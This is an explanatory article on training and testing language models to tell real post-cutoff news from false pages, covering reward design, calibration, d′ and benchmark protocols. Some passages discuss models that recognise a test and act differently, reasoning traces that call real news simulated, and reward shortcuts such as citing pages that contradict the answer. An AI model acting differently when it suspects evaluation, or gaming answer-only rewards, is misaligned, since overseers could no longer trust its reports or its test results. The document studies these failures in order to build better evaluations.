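GRPO, a common training method, can cancel the effect of this setting. It scores several attempts at a question, then subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose two attempts decline and score 0, while four are wrong and score −λ. After the division, the scores become +1.41 and −0.71 whatever λ is, so a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect here as a penalty of 10. Yang and colleagues therefore left out the division.

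When shown eight false copies, Qwen2.5-7B trained with EchoSpec changed 29% of its correct answers to the false one, compared with 59 to 73% for seven earlier search models. It still answered only 17% of the questions correctly in this test. It also remained poor at noticing missing evidence, declining to answer 38% of questions when the evidence was missing and 28% when it was present. Llama 3.1 8B did better, declining 53% and 25% respectively, but this result comes from a single training run.

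Training on one kind of conflict can weaken a model on another. *ReCon* compares several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on conflicts between documents and conflicts with memory:

| Training | F1, conflicts between documents | F1, conflicts with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds mixed | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| Documents first, then memory | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Memory first, then documents | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

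The model did worse on whichever kind of example it had practised first. ReCon mixes the two kinds and checks which one the model is currently learning less from. It then gives the model more attempts at examples of that kind, restarting failed attempts from a point where the model suddenly became uncertain.

Other researchers reward more than the final answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes an extra reward for correct answers that rest on cited evidence, because rewarding the answer alone lets models take shortcuts. The extra reward might discourage models from citing pages that contradict their answers, as the models in Walters and colleagues' study often did. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) reports that training made a model check doubtful context more often. In one example, the original model copied an error from a corrupted note, while the trained model compared the note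 with an archive and corrected the error.

Some training goals that sound sensible could backfire on news. *AdaSearch* (2025) trains a model to search only when its memory is insufficient, which avoids unnecessary searches. But if the practice questions are all about settled facts, the model may learn to trust its memory whenever it is confident. In *Supersede* (2026), a model reads a series of sessions in which a fact changes, and gets a reward only for giving the current value. This is good practice with real updates, but if the later value is always right, the model may learn to believe whatever is newest, including an old page with a new date. Practice at working out dates from the text could help. *Time-R1* (2025) includes this, using rewards and news from before the cutoff.

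### The share of false pages

If every page in training is true, accepting every claim is the best strategy, and checking doesn't improve the model's results. Adding false pages makes checking useful, but the model also learns how common false pages are in training.

Suppose a share f of the training pages are false, and nothing on a page or elsewhere helps the model tell which. For each page, the model states a probability q that its claim is true, and training uses the Brier score as a penalty. The average penalty is:

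**(1 − f)(1 − q)² + f q²**

Suppose a share f of the training pages is false, and the model is penalized by the squared error of q, the probability it assigns to a page being true. The slope of the expected penalty with respect to q is 2(q − (1 − f)), which is zero when q = 1 − f. The penalty is therefore lowest when q equals the share of training pages that are true. The model learns to output 100% if all the pages are true and 50% if half are false.

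Now suppose only 5% of such pages are false when people use the model. The model should give each page a 95% chance of being true, for an average penalty of 0.0475, but it gives 50%, for a penalty of 0.25.

The problem remains when a page does contain a clue. Suppose a missing author is four times as common on false pages as on true ones. In training, where half of all pages are true, the odds that a page with no author is true are 1 × 1/4, a probability of 20%. In use, where 19 in 20 pages are true, the odds are 19 × 1/4, a probability of about 83%. A model that has learned exactly how strong the clue is will still doubt these pages in use, even though most of them are true.

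A model can be trained on a realistic mix of true and false pages, though it then sees few false ones to learn from. The share of false pages on the web varies by subject, so the share in the training data should too.

A developer can also keep half the pages false but give them less weight. If each true page has a weight of 1.9 and each false page a weight of 0.1, the weighted shares are 95% and 5%, and the best value of q becomes 95%. The model still trains on a wide variety of false pages, although each one affects it less.

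The developer could instead correct the model's probabilities after training. In the example above, multiplying the model's odds by 19 turns 20% into 83%. This works only if true and false pages show the same clues after deployment as they did in training, and false pages that a language model wrote for training may look different from real ones. The developer could also vary the share of false pages during training and state it in each prompt, so that the model learns to use the stated rate instead of memorising one.

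Matched pages like those of Yang and colleagues stop a model from learning that false pages have a certain style. But the matching also deliberately makes each page uninformative, so with equal numbers of true and false pages, a model that stopped at the first page would learn to believe it 50% of the time. Matched pages are most useful when the model can search further and find the original evidence.

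Training should also include plenty of true pages about changes from after the pre-training data ends, so that pages that contradict the model's memory are often right. Researchers often make false pages by altering facts that models already know. If the true pages all agree with the model's memory, contradiction becomes a nearly perfect sign that a page is false. After the cutoff, many contradictions are updates, and the model would reject them. The developer would need to keep adding newer changes, because a model that has practised on a change has probably learned it.

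### Describing the model's situation to it

A simpler proposal is to tell models during training that people will use them long after the cutoff, and that much of the real news they find will seem unlikely based on their training data. Developers could put this in example conversations and in the documents that describe how a model should behave. They could also make a small set of extra parameters for each month to indicate roughly how much time has passed, and switch to the next set each month.

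There seems to be no published test of this proposal, and the related evidence is mixed. jefftk's examples from Gemini support it by showing that a date in the prompt is not always enough. But van Adrichem and colleagues' results suggest that a model could learn to state the right facts about its situation and still reason as if it were an earlier year. Siavoshian and colleagues' failure with additional parameters is less discouraging, because their model had to use the time to choose between old and new facts, while a monthly set of parameters would only have to convey one date.

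The description also has to be balanced, or the model will probably believe more false reports as well as more true ones. The example conversations should include both true and false surprising reports, and show the model looking for the original source before it decides whether to believe them. They could also mention that some conversations will be tests, and that the model should weigh the evidence the same way whether or not it suspects one.

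## How can this ability be tested?

After training a model on a mix of true and false reports, a developer still has to test whether it can tell them apart. Counting its correct answers to questions about recent events is not enough, because a model that accepts every retrieved page as true would also do very well.

### Four requirements

A good test starts with facts that really changed after the model's cutoff. A test that invents changes to stable facts, such as Poland's capital, rewards a model for sticking to its training regardless of what it retrieves, and a test that uses facts that changed before the cutoff mostly measures recall.

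The test also needs false claims that are as surprising as the true ones. For example, a real change of chief executive could be paired with an invented change at a similar company, with a plausible successor. If the false claims are more surprising than the true ones, a model can pass by rejecting anything surprising, and it would then reject a real breakthrough too. Walters and colleagues paired each current claim with an outdated one. This suited their question about stale answers, but it would not work here, because a model that believed every report of a change would judge both claims correctly.

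Facts that have not changed serve as controls for detecting a model that calls everything outdated. Walters and colleagues used transferred athletes and controls who had been at the same club since at least March 2024, and matched the two groups by league level, prominence and time at the club. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar also combine stable facts with ones that changed after the cutoff.

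A single event can supply both questions whose answers have changed and questions whose answers haven't. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 by merging 52 of them and leaving 11 unchanged. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) contains 7,995 questions about the reform. A model that gives the old province for an address in a merged one is giving an outdated answer, while a wrong answer for an address in an unchanged province must have another cause.

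Finally, every prompt has to state the date in the same place. Without a stated date, a tester can't tell whether a model rejected the news or assumed the wrong date. At least 20 of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen examined had learned about the reform. Yet when asked plainly about an old address, 14 of these gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province 68 to 100% of the time when the date was in the system prompt and reasoning was off. With the date in the question and reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

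### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose model A accepts 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones, while model B accepts 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A would score much higher than B on a test made up only of new facts, even though A accepts most false claims.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well a model tells true claims from false ones from how readily it accepts claims in general. It treats the model as if it gave every claim a credibility score. The scores of true claims and false claims form two overlapping bell curves, and the model accepts any claim that scores above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). If H is the share of true claims that the model accepts and F is the share of false ones, then:

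**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2**

The function z(p) converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell true claims from false ones. A threshold of 0 lies midway between the two curves, a negative threshold means the model accepts claims readily, and a positive one means it is cautious about accepting them.

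For A, d′ is 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. For B, it is 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.81.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Threshold | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy if all claims are true | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 90% are true | 90% | 72% |
| Accuracy if half are true | 68% | 80% |

The accuracy figures depend on the mix of claims, and A is more accurate whenever more than two thirds are true. But B is better at telling true claims from false ones. If its developer lowered its threshold until it also accepted 95% of true claims, it would accept about 44% of false ones, compared with A's 60%. B would then be slightly more accurate than A even on the mix that is 90% true. A developer can often move a threshold with a sentence in the prompt, but raising d′ takes better evidence or better judgement.

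This problem occurs in real results. In another paper called *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions about facts that had not changed. Google's small Gemma 3 4B said yes to about 81% of the questions whose correct answer was yes and 63% of those whose correct answer was no. Its d′ was only 0.55, although the 81% looks respectable on its own.

The method assumes that the two curves have the same width, so d′ is an approximation. It also fails when the share of claims accepted is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total before calculating the share.

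### What existing tests can detect

When FreshQA came out in 2023, its 600 questions could show whether search helped a model with recent facts, but newer models can answer many of them from memory. On the 49 FreshQA questions that Hu and colleagues selected, GPT-5.4 scored 69% without search and 86% with it.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. OpenAI's o3, with search, answered 46% correctly when the answer had last changed before 2024, but only about 15% when it had changed in 2024 or 2025. The test can therefore reveal trouble with recent facts, but not whether disbelief causes it, since the questions are difficult in many other ways. Five researchers with unrestricted use of Google averaged 39% on a sample of 50, and the best of them scored 64%. In addition, 111 of the 254 questions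 were chosen because particular models, including GPT-4.1, had repeatedly failed them, so those models were guaranteed to score zero on this subset.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, automated the search for changed facts by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia. They generated 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. A right answer scores 1 point, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. When Llama 3.1 70B read the right passage and two irrelevant ones, it answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly. Adding one outdated passage lowered the share of correct answers to 81% and raised the share of wrong ones to 15%.

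HoH can thus detect confusion between old and new versions of a fact. But a model can do well on both HoH and SealQA's version with fixed documents by trusting the newest relevant page, which fails on republished pages. HoH's prompt includes each passage's date and an instruction to prefer the newest information. Test designers can check for this shortcut by scoring a simple program that always answers from the newest relevant page. If the program does nearly as well as the models, the test can't show whether the models judged the pages.

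The passages should also appear in random order. With five irrelevant passages added, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 60% of HoH questions correctly when the oldest passage came first and 38% when the newest came first.

Nakshatri and colleagues built evolveQA from dated announcements about cloud computing services and disease outbreaks. For each model, they discarded documents from after its training cutoff, so evolveQA can test whether a model recalls the latest fact it learned, but not how it treats newer information. Models scored 12 to 51% on open questions about changed facts and 53 to 76% on multiple-choice versions. When their open answer was outdated, models still picked the right option in 32 to 45% of cases, depending on the subject. A multiple-choice test would therefore overstate how often users get the current answer.

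*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, tests models on changes in an invented user's life. In one example, the user mentions cycling to work and, months later, a broken leg. The model has to infer that its note about cycling no longer applies, because the user never says so. The best model tested scored 55% on 1,200 questions about 400 such changes. The test measures whether a model follows the consequences of an update but, since the user is always truthful, not whether it can recognise a false one.

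None of these tests, nor the two described under the requirements, has everything that a test of surprising news needs.

| Test | Real changes after the cutoff | False claims, other than outdated ones | Unchanged controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Fewer with each new model | Some false premises | Some |
| SealQA | Some | Some misleading pages and false premises | Some, not matched |
| HoH | Yes, for older models | No | No |
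| evolveQA | No | Yes | Yes |
| STALE | No, the users are invented | No | No |
| ViAdminShift | Yes, for older models | No | Yes |
| Walters and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

Fact-checking sets do include false claims. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 true and false claims and allows the answer "Unknown". On claims about events, Llama 3.1 70B gave that answer 36% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15%. Allowing "Unknown" is a good idea, but a single rate doesn't show whether the model was unsure about the false claims or the true ones.

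### Leaks and expired answers

A model may know about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model's parameters can't contain anything from after its release date, and suggest that a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff may be enough. The date a change is announced also matters, because companies often name a new chief executive weeks ahead. Walters and colleagues therefore excluded anything announced before February 1, 2026, even if it took effect after the latest cutoff, on February 16.

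The wording of the questions can also leak answers. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so yes-or-no questions written from news articles tend to have predictable answers. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of one such set. A team can run the same check by training a simple program on the wording of its claims alone. If the program beats chance, the true and false claims are not well matched. Phan and Nguyen found a more direct leak in 779 of their questions, which already contained the new name of a district's subdivision. They left these questions out of their main comparison.

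*NeoQA*, by Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, avoids leaks from training data by using invented news events, people and articles. This is a good way to test whether a model reads evidence carefully, but it can't test whether a model mistakes real news for fiction, because a model that called these articles fictional would be right.

Answer keys also go out of date. Hu and colleagues found that 76% of the errors in their reference answers were answers that had changed since they were written, and in another 10% the source page no longer supported the answer. An outdated key is especially harmful in this kind of test because up-to-date answers get marked wrong and outdated ones right. A change invented for the test can also come true, for example if a company later appoints the person named in a false claim.

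Pham and colleagues record the year each answer last changed and a date for its next review. *EvoWiki* (2024) sorts facts into stable, changed and new by comparing their dates with a model's cutoff, so the benchmark's designers can sort them again for a newer model. Putting a date in each question would keep its answer valid permanently, but Phan and Nguyen's results suggest it would also make the question easier.

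### Searches that change

Search results vary from day to day, so two models tested a week apart may read different pages. Walters and colleagues avoided this by using saved lists of results, but a model got the same list whatever query it wrote, so the test did not penalize bad queries. They also had to add the right page to 62 of the 223 lists because it was not among the top ten results. Saved results are better for comparing how models judge pages, but live search is needed to test whether models can find those pages.

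If the questions are public, a model with live search may find the answer key. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out for GPT-5. A team should keep its questions private until it has finished testing.

### Models that recognise a test

Knowing that a question is part of a test can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows its answer is being graded in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

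Odd website names, a date that doesn't fit or a run of startling pages can reveal that surprising news is part of a test. The model may then be more suspicious than it would be in ordinary use. Putting each question in a separate conversation, wording it as a user would and including plenty of routine news should make this less likely.

If a team saves web pages in August and uses them in December to test a model, telling it that today is August 8, the situation is simulated, and a model that treats it as simulated is correct. A fair test of whether a model mistakes the present for a simulation therefore has to use the real date, live search and real pages.

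### What the reasoning trace adds

In such a test, a model can answer correctly while describing the search results as simulated in its reasoning trace, as jefftk found with Gemini. Scoring only the answer would miss this mistaken belief, which could cause errors in other tasks.

The grader should record separately whether the trace treats the date as real, whether it treats the news as real, and whether it mentions that this may be a test. "This may be an evaluation, but PayPal has changed its chief executive" is correct about both the possible test and the news. Only treating the date or the news as fake counts as an error.

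Because traces can be incomplete, one with no sign of doubt is weaker evidence. Chao and colleagues' three types of question offer a check that doesn't depend on the trace. Applied to the school that replaced Tom Hale with Anna Reyes, they would be:

- **Asking directly.** "Is Tom Hale still the head teacher?"
- **Assuming the old fact.** "Write an invitation to Tom Hale, the head teacher."
- **Relying on the new fact without mentioning it.** "Write an invitation to the school's head teacher."

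A model that answers the direct question correctly but addresses the last invitation to Hale has reported the change without using it.

### A protocol for a small team

Two or three people could run a test that meets all four requirements. Walters and colleagues' study grew out of a master's dissertation, and Hu and colleagues spent about $700 on their experiments.

1. **Collect the claims.** Find 250 real changes from after the model's release, using original records such as company filings. Include some wholly new events and about 25 startling ones. Write 250 invented changes of the same kinds, and add 100 facts that have not changed.
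2. **Match them.** Ask the model how likely each claim is without showing it any documents. Replace claims until the real and invented changes seem equally likely on average, and drop any change that the model already knows.
3. **Prepare the pages.** Put every claim on a short page from an unfamiliar publisher, and have the same program write all of them. Save ten search results for each claim, including an official page that settles it. Two people should confirm that they can reach the right answer from these results.
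4. **Run three conditions.** The model reads the page with no date in the prompt, with today's date, and with today's date and a tool that searches the saved results. Finish within a few days of saving them, so that the date and the official pages are still current.
5. **Grade three responses.** Record whether the model defers, flags or resists. Let it answer in ordinary prose, because a required answer format can change its behaviour. Another model can do the first round of grading, but a person should confirm every failure, as in Walters and colleagues' study.

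This comes to 1,800 replies for each model. The best responses are:

| Claim | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | Flag | Defer |
| Invented change | Flag | Resist |
| Unchanged fact | Defer | Defer |

Without search, nothing on the pages separates real changes from invented ones, so d′ should be close to 0. A clearly higher value would indicate a leak or a poor match between the real and invented changes. The two conditions without search measure how readily the model accepts news and how much the date affects this. The search condition measures how well the model tells true claims from false ones.

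We can calculate d′ in two ways from the three responses. Suppose that, with search, a model defers to 70% of real changes, flags 20% and resists 10%, while it defers to 10% of invented changes, flags 20% and resists 70%. If only deferring counts as acceptance, the model accepts 70% of real changes and 10% of invented ones, and d′ is 1.8. If flagging counts too, it accepts 90% and 30%, and d′ is again 1.8. This agreement suggests that the claims the model flagged were harder to judge. A model that flagged everything would have a d′ of 0 on both calculations.

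The test needs enough claims to tell the models apart. With 250 of each kind, the standard error of the difference between models A and B would be about 0.2, half the actual difference of 0.4. With 60 of each, it would be about 0.4, and the team could not tell which model was better. Because there are only 25 startling changes, the figure for them is rough, with a margin of error of up to 20 percentage points either way.

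The team should also ask the model about 60 of the real changes with live search turned on, save every page it opens, and read all 60 traces. If the model treats real news as fiction 5% of the time, the team has a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.
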